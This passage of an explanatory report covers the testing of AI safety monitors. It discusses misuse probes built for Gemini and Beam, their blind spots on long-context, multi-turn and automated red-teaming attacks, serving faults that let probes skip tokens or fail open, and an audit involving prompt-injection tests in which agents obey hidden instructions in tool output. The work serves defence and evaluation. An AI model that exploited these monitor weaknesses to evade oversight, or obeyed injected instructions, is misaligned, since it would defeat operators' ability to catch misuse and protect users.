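| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
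|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear only | Passed; proved safe | Failed; not proved | Failed; not proved |
| Highway, trained on all four | Passed; proved safe | Passed; proved safe | Passed; proved safe |
| City, trained on clear only | Failed; not proved | Failed; not proved | Failed; not proved |
| City, trained on all four | Passed; not proved | Passed; not proved | Passed; proved safe |

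The calculation agreed with the drive in ten of twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence because the team had chosen the 1.85-second figure to fit the highway drives, although the verdicts there stay the same across a fairly wide range of values. The team kept the same figure for the city road, where both disagreements occurred. They arose because the calculation lets the fog or darkness vary from one point to the next. The team found patterns of this kind that pushed the average error about 20% over the limit, but the simulator can't produce those patterns in a drive.

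The city network trained only on clear images had a calculated error of 69% of the limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun, so it would have passed a check of those two settings alone. Its error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, about 41% of full fog and 60% of full low sun. Ghalan and colleagues present these as failures hidden between the test cases. However, the car left its lane while driving in full fog and full low sun, which the failures at weaker settings can't explain. When a car begins to drift, its camera records the road from new positions, and this may have made the errors grow. The team has not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

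Such a proof also doesn't guarantee a comfortable margin. The city network passed with a proof in low sun but drifted the full 2.19 feet on its worst lap. At night, the same network drifted only 1.00 foot and got no proof. The calculation bounds how far a condition shifts the wheel angle from its clear-weather value, so a car that already drives badly in clear weather may have little margin left.

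The results also depend on whether the blended images represent real conditions. The team first tried a standard mathematical model of fog. Its images closely matched the simulator's, but the network responded to them far more strongly. The team left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that a single parameter can't capture.

### What blocks the same approach for language models

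A language model has no equivalent of the fog dial, because no continuous path of ordinary sentences leads from a blunt request to a disguised one. A verifier could blend the vectors of two prompts, but most blends would not correspond to any text a person could type. Ghalan and colleagues describe the same problem with older methods for images, in which a set large enough to include a night scene also includes pictures that no camera could take.

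Size is another obstacle. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified had about 102,000 simple units. They had trained it to imitate a larger network because larger networks take more computation to verify, but a proof about the imitation does not carry over to the original. Deeper networks also gave limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower networks with the same number of units. Language models have billions of parameters in dozens of layers, and their attention blocks multiply uncertain quantities together, which tends to widen the limits further.

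Even with a tight calculation, a verifier would need a definition of failure. In driving, failure can be defined as crossing the edge of the lane, and physics relates the wheel angle to the car's path, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. A language model also adds each token it generates to its own input, so a tiny change in one probability can change the rest of the answer.

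Developers could prove some narrower claims about internal controls. If a developer adds a steering vector at the layer that a linear probe reads, the probe's score changes linearly with the strength α. In the three-number example from earlier, the score is 2 − 6α, and the alarm threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a score of 1.39. The alarm therefore still fires at every strength up to about 0.10, which is an exact result for a continuous range. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the layers in between make the relationship nonlinear, and the developer needs bound propagation again. But for a fixed prompt, the strength is still a single parameter, like the density of fog, so it would be sensible to try this on a small model. The proof would cover only that prompt and the next token.

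## Two misuse probes built for deployment: Gemini and Beam

In 2026 Google and Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, each published detailed tests of probes meant to catch people using their models for cyberattacks. Both companies collected labelled examples, fixed a threshold and counted errors under several conditions, without attempting a formal proof. The error rates differ so much between conditions that no single rate describes either company's probe.

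### Google's test conditions

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that read the user's input but not the model's answer. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because requests to attack a system resemble requests to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. The team therefore tested the probes on ordinary traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless questions about security such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

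Nearly all the training examples were short. They included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The team left out long prompts because a prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations, and a dataset of these doesn't fit in the training chips' memory. Training one probe on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold.

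No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team chose each threshold using a validation set whose ordinary prompts had nothing to do with programming, while the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about programming. This makes the test more realistic, because a threshold tuned on data just like the test data would make a probe look better than it is.

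To choose a threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

loss = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would affect far more people than the attacks would.

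The weights are a judgement, and they strongly affect the result. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the design they later selected flagged 1.64% of harmless security conversations but missed 39.38% of multi-turn attacks. With the weight of 5, it flagged 11.48% and missed 26.25%.

### Passing on short prompts and failing on long ones

The table compares two probes with a text monitor, which is Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the input. The "selected probe" is the one the team chose for further experiments.

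| Condition | In training data | Ordinary attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False-positive rate** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | Yes | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
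| Short attacks | Yes | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long-context attacks | No | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red-teaming | No | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The two probes performed almost equally well on short attacks, but the ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so a developer who tested it only on those would have found no errors.

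The failure comes from averaging. An attention probe scores a prompt by taking a weighted average over its tokens, and it learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ aᵢsᵢ / Σ aᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of token i and aᵢ its weight. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a score of 4 and a weight of 1,000, and that every other token has a score of −2 and a weight of 1. If the prompt contains 1,000 other tokens, the average is 3.88 and the probe raises an alarm at any threshold near zero. The harmless long prompts in Google's test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code from public repositories. With 900,000 other tokens, the average falls to −1.68. The probe still gives each harmful token a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, but there are now 18,000 ordinary tokens for each harmful one.

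The selected probe avoids this by sliding a ten-token window over the text and taking the highest weighted average. In the example, any ten tokens inside the harmful request average 4, however long the rest of the text is.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every window is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless window in ten million scores too high, a prompt with 1,000 windows has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt with 900,000 has about an 8.6% chance. One design in the study added up the highest single-token scores from 20 learned scorers. It caught every long-context attack but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe flagged only 1.23%, probably in large part because it averages over ten tokens.

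An attention probe trained on long prompts can also learn to handle them, and the team's version missed only 1.34% of long-context attacks. The selected design did nearly as well without that training, which takes 22 times the resources.

Windows helped much less with multi-turn attacks, in which the user begins with innocent questions and becomes openly malicious only after several turns. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 41 training examples may have been too few. A linear probe with a running average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless security conversations, so it had mostly learned to react to the subject of security.

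### Adding a language model, and how sure the results are

Because the probe and the text monitor fail on different inputs, the team combined them in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and passes everything in between to the text monitor. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from passing about 8% of the requests to Flash.

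A cascade helps only when the probe is unsure. In the worked example, the attention probe gives the long attack a score of −1.68, close to the −2 of a completely harmless prompt. A cascade built on that probe would therefore not send the attack to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they explored the cascade's thresholds on the test data, but they don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter. They also used test results to select a probe. Both choices tend to make the reported figures a little better than results on new data. Under the US military's manual, developers have no access to the final test set, which avoids this problem.

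The comparison with language models is also less settled than parts of the study suggest. The team writes that a variant of the selected probe outperformed all the language models, but their results table shows an overall error of 2.50% for that variant and 2.64% for the selected probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars are wide enough that these differences may mean little.

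The error bars for the probes and the language models also measure different things. The team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. A probe's error bar shows how much its test result might change if the team repeated this with 100 new starting points. A language model's error bar shows only how much its result might change with another set of test prompts, which the probe's error bar leaves out. Neither accounts for errors from wrong labels or from traffic unlike the test data.

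Some conditions also had few examples. The false-positive rates for harmless security conversations are all consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, so the selected probe's 11.48% would be seven false alarms. With so few conversations, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

### A probe that scores each passage

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe that Reflection AI built for Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and scores every token of a session, including the user's requests, the model's reasoning and answers, and the commands the model issues when it works as an agent. It keeps a running summary of 128 numbers, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token.

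A probe that runs while a model is answering has to identify which parts of the conversation are harmful. If a user asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the probe should flag the request but not the refusal. A probe can't learn this from one label for the whole conversation, because that label marks the refusal as harmful too. So Reflection AI had a language model split each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each passage separately. The training set had about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations.

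To test whether passage labels helped, the team trained pairs of probes that differed only in whether they learned from labels on passages or on whole conversations. They measured AUROC only over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. In one pair, the passage-label probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests, and the conversation-label probe scored 0.641. For harmful help from the model, the scores were 0.863 and 0.614. However, the conversation-label probe was slightly better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, at 0.958 against 0.947. A developer who only needs to decide which users to investigate may therefore prefer conversation labels, which are cheaper.

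The labels are a weak point because a model assigned them, not a human expert. The model worked through a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy and left a passage unlabelled when the possible answers led to different verdicts. The team excluded those passages from both training and testing, so the results don't cover the most ambiguous cases.

The labelling model also made mistakes. In conversations that contained some harm, the probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless. When the team read these passages, many seemed to be harmful, so the real false-positive rate may be lower than reported. Labelling mistakes can also make the probe look more accurate than it is. If the labelling model consistently overlooks one kind of attack, the probe will learn to overlook it too, and the test will count each miss as a correct answer.

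### The same threshold on different data

The team set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and kept them fixed for every later test. On Reflection AI's own test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, an open language model the team used as a text monitor, caught 72.7% of harmful passages. With stricter thresholds, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages.

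The probe outperforms Kimi K3 mostly at locating harm within a conversation. If one alarm anywhere in a harmful conversation counts as catching it, the probe caught 94.1% of the conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%.

The probe caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark of requests with no conversation before them, compared with 94.7% of those in Reflection AI's own test set. It had the highest AUROC of any monitor on CyberSecEval, at 0.962, but all three text monitors ranked cases better at false-positive rates below 10%, the range that matters most in practice.

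False-positive rates varied even more, although the thresholds were the same throughout.

| Harmless data | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.56% |
| Reflection AI's synthetic conversations | 2.48% |
| Isolated security requests (CyberSecEval) | 5.73% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Conversations from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
| Conversations from Gray Swan, a security company | 19.30% |

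The probe flagged 18 of the 3,217 coding sessions, some of which were as long as a million tokens. This is the best evidence that it would rarely flag ordinary programmers. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.57 percentage points, but the overall pattern is plausible because harmless security work looks more like an attack than ordinary programming does. A service with 10,000 harmless sessions a day could expect about 56 false alarms if its users resemble those in SWE-chat, or about 540 if they resemble the main test set. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but they also need calibration data that resemble real use.

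The 93.1% figure also conceals when the alarm came. Of the 2,828 test conversations that contained harm:

- 279 had their first alarm before the first harmful passage;
- 1,586 had it during that passage;
- 795 had it only later;
- 168 had no alarm.

In about a third of harmful conversations, the first harmful passage ended before the probe raised any alarm. This delay matters little if the passage was only a request, but more if the model had already run a harmful command.

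Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had recorded against Beam. Of these attempts, 8.27% had succeeded. The probe flagged most of the successes, leaving 0.56% of all attempts successful and unflagged, which is coincidentally the same as the SWE-chat rate. The attempts covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and for 16 of them at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to evade it. No developer has yet shown that a misuse probe withstands determined evasion.

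### What the probe costs to run

The team measured how much the probe slowed Beam by serving Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) to up to 64 users at once and releasing each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, output at 64 users fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced output by only 0.6%, but that figure doesn't account for the extra GPU. The operator pays for five GPUs to do slightly less than the work of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20%.

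### Faults that appear only in live service

Developers usually test a probe offline, by recording activations and scoring them. In deployment, other software has to deliver the right activations to the probe in time and act on the score. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for doing this, and several faults the library has to avoid.

A bug can assign one user's activations to another. To save time, serving software processes many requests together and stacks their activations as rows of one table, whose layout changes at every step. Suppose Ann's new prompt fills rows 1 to 3 and Bob's answer is in row 4. At the next step, Ann's answer needs only row 1, Bob's has finished, and Carol's prompt fills rows 2 to 5. A probe that still treats row 4 as Bob's will score Carol's text under Bob's name. The library prevents this by recomputing each row's request and token at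 every step.

The software can also supply the wrong vector. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the layers of some models return two vectors that must be added to get the activation. Code that takes only the first gets the feed-forward block's update. The probe still produces a score, without an error, from a kind of vector it wasn't trained on. An offline test would miss this fault if it used different software that returns the complete activation.

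Khatri tests for this by running the same prompt through the same small model in vLLM and in a standard research library, and checking that the activations agree to within 0.1% at every token. Capturing the wrong vector would give an error about as large as the activation itself. The check passed on two tiny models with random weights. The developer of a deployed probe could run the same check on the full model under heavy traffic, when the layout of the rows changes most.

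Scores can also arrive too late. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks whether to stop any request, so at least one more token appears after an alarm, and sometimes several when the system is busy. Reflection AI avoids this by holding back each token until its score arrives, but users wait longer.

A slow probe may skip tokens. Khatri ran a deliberately slow probe alongside text generation in a small model. When the queue was full, the library discarded activations, and the probe scored only about half of the 1,008 activations it should have. When the library instead made the model wait, the probe scored all of them, but output fell by 53%. A harmful passage of a few tokens could fall entirely within the discarded half, although an offline test would have included it.

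Finally, the operator has to decide what happens when the probe crashes or takes too long. The system can either fail open, which lets the answer continue, or fail closed, which stops it. Failing closed is safer against misuse, but harmless users then lose service when the probe fails. Offline error rates don't account for these failures, because they are calculated as if every input gets a score.

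By default, Khatri's library removes the probe's time limit after five consecutive failures and logs a warning. The operator's timeout rule then no longer applies, so testing a single timeout would not show how the system behaves during a long failure. Testers would need to make the probe fail repeatedly under load and record which answers reach users.

Khatri's evidence is mostly about design. The speed measurements come from a small, old model on a laptop. The vLLM version is experimental and doesn't work with a common speed setting, because that setting bypasses the code that captures activations.

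### How other developers have built theirs

OpenAI and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, also published accounts of their monitors in late 2026. Alfano and colleagues describe the probe in OpenAI's *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* as an attention probe trained on labels for whole conversation turns. Goodfire built cyber monitors for Kimi K3 and connected them to serving software, but did not release that part of the work openly. If the safeguards on GPT-5.6 block a prompt, OpenAI lets users retry it on a less capable model, which makes a false positive less disruptive.

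Anthropic's system differs more from the other two. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

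final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In Google's cascade, by contrast, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's, and very high probe scores count as attacks without a second check.

Anthropic labels whole exchanges, so it faces the problem that Reflection AI solved with passage labels. It addresses this in training by giving most of the weight to the tokens the probe already scores highest. If three tokens in a harmful exchange score −3, −3 and 2, the third receives about 98.7% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalized for giving the harmless opening low scores. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

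Anthropic also measured how often its system would interrupt real users. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran the system in shadow deployment, where the system classified live traffic but its verdicts did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Because the probe runs first, the system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran a language-model classifier on all traffic.

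These rates are averages over all users. In an earlier comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 and language-model classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. Scientists may therefore see more false alarms than the overall rate suggests, as security workers would with the Beam probe.

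A shadow deployment tests the serving software and the real mix of users together, which no offline dataset can do. It can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would help only if harm were fairly common. If one in 100,000 of those exchanges were harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one.

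## From a probe's score to a reliable alarm

Google, Reflection AI and Anthropic each turned a probe's scores into alarms by setting a threshold, but they counted alarms over different units, such as prompts, passages or exchanges. Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, argues that such choices determine what a test result means, so a developer has to make them before running the test. Gao's October 2026 audit applies this rule to monitors in four settings and finds that the evidence does not show that the alarm works as intended in any of them.

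### Eight choices to make before the test

Gao mainly uses AgentDojo, a public test of agents, which are language models that use tools such as a messaging app. An attacker hides an instruction in text that a tool returns, and the agent may obey it instead of the user. Gao's agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The probe read the model's activations after the agent had received the hidden instruction but before its next step, and predicted whether the agent would obey it.

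Developers have to fix eight items in advance:

| Item | What the developer states | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | Whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations may read | All the text visible to the agent so far |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same, so that none is in both the training and test data | The user's task |
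| Timing | When the probe reads the activations | Before the agent's next step |
| Unit | What counts as one case | Ten attempts at one task |
| Comparator | Which rival monitor the probe has to beat | A text classifier plus forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | Which data and which rule set the threshold | The highest-scoring harmless attempts at separate tasks |
| Cost | What monitoring and false alarms cost | Error counts only; no cost of review |

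Changing any item changes what the test measures. Identity is easy to get wrong. In another of Gao's settings, 207 of the 969 test requests had also appeared in the training data, so Gao repeated the analysis without them.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were false. The audit includes little about the consequences of these false alarms, which can determine whether a monitor is usable. An operator might accept such rates if each false alarm takes a reviewer one minute, but probably not if it cancels a customer's task.

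### Three levels of claim

The weakest claim in Gao's scheme is that information about the target is readable from the activations, which a probe can support by ranking new cases well. A stronger claim is that the probe adds predictive value, which requires it to improve on a good text monitor that reads the same conversation up to the same moment. The strongest claim is that the alarm policy is valid. This requires a threshold, fixed in advance, that keeps false alarms within the limit on new cases and catches enough of the positive ones, a minimum Gao set at 80%. The test must also include enough positive cases to measure that recall.

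A high AUROC supports only the weakest claim about a probe. Even if an alarm policy is valid, acting on its alarms may not help, and Gao treats this as a separate question. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 made agents less successful.

### Errors per message and errors per task

Suppose a probe checks every message an agent writes and has a 5% false-positive rate per message. If a harmless task takes ten messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

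1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a probe flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it has a 64.2% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a task with 20 harmless messages. To keep that chance at 5% in a task with ten, the probe could flag only about 0.5% of harmless messages.

Errors within a task are rarely independent, because the messages share a subject and often the same wording. With a 5% rate per message, the rate per task is 5% if the probe always gives all ten messages the same verdict, and 50% if it never flags two messages in the same task. The rate per task could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing more messages doesn't narrow that range.

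Gao solves this by treating each task as one unit and keeping only its highest score. If that score is below the threshold, the task raises no alarm, no matter how its messages are related. Reflection AI similarly set its thresholds on whole harmless conversations, which works as long as a user's task fits into one conversation.

In AgentDojo, Gao ran each task ten times because the agent's choices are partly random and a real system may retry. A task can therefore have both safe and unsafe attempts. The highest score among its safe attempts shows whether the task would cause a false alarm, and the highest score among its unsafe attempts shows whether the monitor would detect the attack.

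### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

The usual threshold is the score that 5% of the harmless calibration cases exceed, but it often triggers false alarms on more than 5% of all harmless cases. The calibration cases are a sample, and by chance their highest scores are often lower than those of harmless cases in general. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

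Gao uses a stricter rule that Tong and colleagues developed. Suppose a developer scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. More than 5% of all harmless cases will exceed this threshold only if all m scores fall below the score that exactly 5% of harmless cases exceed. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless cases will exceed the threshold. The same arithmetic applies to a run of tests without a failure. A 10% limit needs 29 cases.

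With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit α is at most

Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

This is the probability that fewer than r of the m cases fall in the top fraction α. For a 5% limit, the second-highest score can serve as the threshold with at least 93 cases. Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases for AgentDojo, so the threshold was the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

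With fewer than 59 cases, even the highest observed score is too low to certify a 5% limit. A developer could set the threshold above that score, but would have no data to determine how far above. Gao's policy then abstains by setting no finite threshold, raising no alarms and reporting that it could not be calibrated. Reporting only a 0% false-positive rate would be misleading, because the monitor is effectively switched off. The operator needs another safeguard until more cases are available.

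The certificate is valid only if the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in use. It limits the average rate, not the rate for each group of users, and it does not guarantee any level of recall.

### Results in the four settings

The table shows Gao's combined monitor, which uses both activations and text. "Negative cases" are those without the predicted event.

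| Setting | Negative calibration cases | AUROC | False-positive rate and recall, 5% limit | False-positive rate and recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%; 64.2% | 2.3%; 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%; 71.9% | 9.1%; 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0.0%; 2.6% | 20.0%; 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | Abstained | Abstained |

The high-stakes requests come from McKenzie and colleagues. In the refusal setting, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, will refuse a request. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software.

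In the first two settings, false alarms stayed within the limits but recall fell short of 80%, partly because the thresholds had to be certified. With only 69 negative cases, the 5% threshold for high-stakes requests had to be set at the highest score among them, and it flagged far fewer harmless requests than the limit allowed. For refusals, certifying the activation probe's 10% threshold lowered recall from 81.3% to 77.8%, but the uncertified threshold exceeded the limit, with an 11.4% false-positive rate. At 5%, even the uncertified threshold had a recall of only 74.8%, so the main problem there is that the two groups' scores overlap.

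Gao also trained a refusal probe to perform well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that limit. The finding is tentative. Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original.

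The AgentDojo results were much weaker. The monitor with the best AUROC, 0.922, was the one described at the start of the report, which averaged activations over the whole request. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. The 5% threshold depended on only the two highest-scoring harmless calibration cases. The AUROC also compares single attempts, whereas the detection figures treat ten attempts as one case. Although 38 cases is a small sample, a monitor with 10% recall would miss all of them only about 2% of the time if the cases were independent.

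The problem with the other AgentDojo monitors was too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for both the text monitor and the combined monitor. Gao calculates that the probe would have had only a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The distributions probably differed because the user tasks were different, even though the agent and the software were identical.

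The text monitor failed as badly as the probe, so this problem isn't specific to activations. However, when Guan and colleagues compared four probes with two text monitors, thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms gave between 10.4% and 19.0% for the probes, but only 5.6% and 6.2% for the text monitors.

The averages also hide differences between applications. At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo monitors raised correct alarms only in tasks that used Slack, a workplace messaging app. The text monitor flagged 14.3% of the harmless Slack cases but 2.7% of harmless cases overall.

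The ST-WebAgentBench failure resulted from too few independent cases. The test data contained 2,237 scored actions, but they came from variations on a small number of tasks. With 23 independent negative cases for calibration, even if we set the alarm threshold at their highest score, we can only certify that the false-alarm rate is below about 12%.

Under Gao's rules, the first two settings support the claim that activations add predictive value, and the other two support only the claim that information is readable. The audit is small. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack, with 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao required. Larger models might give clearer signals. Because no monitor passed, the audit can't show how well a passing monitor would perform in deployment.

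The number of attempts per task also affects recall a great deal. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each task and recalibrated, the text monitor's recall at the 5% limit was 35.7%, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. At the 10% limit, its recall ranged from 4.8% to 94.4% depending on which single attempt Gao used. Some of this variation is noise, since the first attempts included only 14 positive cases. But a developer whose agent tries each task once can't rely on the ten-attempt figures, because the monitor's recall could be higher or lower.

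### A weaker guarantee from fewer cases

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), would have given ST-WebAgentBench a threshold. It limits the false-positive rate on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. If a threshold flags k of n harmless calibration cases, the rule for a limit ε is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

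The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the chance that the next harmless case raises an alarm. For a 5% limit, the rule needs only 19 harmless cases. With 100 cases, it allows four false alarms, while Gao's rule allows one.

The lower threshold catches more attacks but is more likely to exceed the false-positive limit. With 100 cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is about 44%, compared with about 4% under Gao's rule. With the 23 cases from ST-WebAgentBench, the chance under the lower threshold is about 31%. A company that calibrates hundreds of monitors separately might accept this risk because their average false-positive rate stays within the limit, but a company with one monitor depends on a single calibration set.

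Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested conformal risk control alongside a stricter version whose guarantee, like that of Gao's rule, holds with high probability. They set one threshold for each whole answer or conversation, so an alarm at any step counts. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits on mathematics problems and on harmful conversations. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more elaborate statistical methods.

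Recall depended on the quality of the scores. Monitors that used a classifier trained to judge partial answers caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset, while those that used a general safety classifier caught fewer than 80% in another. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a signal that needs almost no extra computation, the probability the model had assigned to the least likely token it generated in each step. Near a 30% limit on false alarms, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%. They did not test activation probes.

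A developer can use the same method to limit missed detections, but false alarms then rise as far as that limit requires. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limited both errors at once for a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. Their method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where it did set one. A standard method that always sets a threshold kept false alarms within the limit in 57–71% of runs.

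On unfamiliar tasks, the new method kept false alarms within the limit in 40–86% of its certified runs, while the standard method did so in at most 21% of runs. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because its percentages exclude the runs in which it abstained, and those may have been the hardest.

Limits on both errors also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. If a fraction π of cases are harmful, recall is at least β and the false-positive rate is at most α, that share is at least

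πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

For the robots, which failed often, the minimum share of alarms that were real was 58–71%. Misuse is much rarer. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, meeting Gao's requirements of 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate guarantees only that at least about 1.6% of a monitor's alarms are real. Such a monitor could pass cases to a second check, but it shouldn't block users on its own.

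### What activations add to the text

A model computes its activations from its input, so in principle they contain no information that the input lacks. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) rebuilt activations by running recorded conversations through the model again. Monitors trained on the rebuilt activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones. Activations can add information only if the text monitor lacks some of the model's input, such as the developer's hidden instructions.

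Activations could still make the information easier to learn from or possible to extract with less computation. In Gao's high-stakes setting, adding them to a text monitor raised recall at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2%. But that text monitor was a simple word-based classifier, and McKenzie and colleagues found that large language models detect high-stakes requests better than probes do. In the refusal setting, where the text monitor included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, the gain was 10.6 percentage points. In AgentDojo there was no gain. These results suggest that activations add less when the text monitor is better, although the settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

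Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a monitor benefits from access to the exact computation that produced an answer. They gave models online forum posts in which people asked whether they had been in the wrong, along with a hint that favoured one answer. When a model agreed with the hint, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights in the same model, which the researchers switched on only after the model had answered.

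They then trained rival monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. They paraphrased the story in one version, put the whole exchange into a single message in another, and added an instruction at the start in a third. Each alteration changes the activations but keeps most or all of the text. Across four models, monitors with the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the best rival's AUROC was never more than 0.014 lower.

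The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the story changed the correct prediction. A simpler method looks only at how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative. It had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 overall, but for one model it scored 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest.

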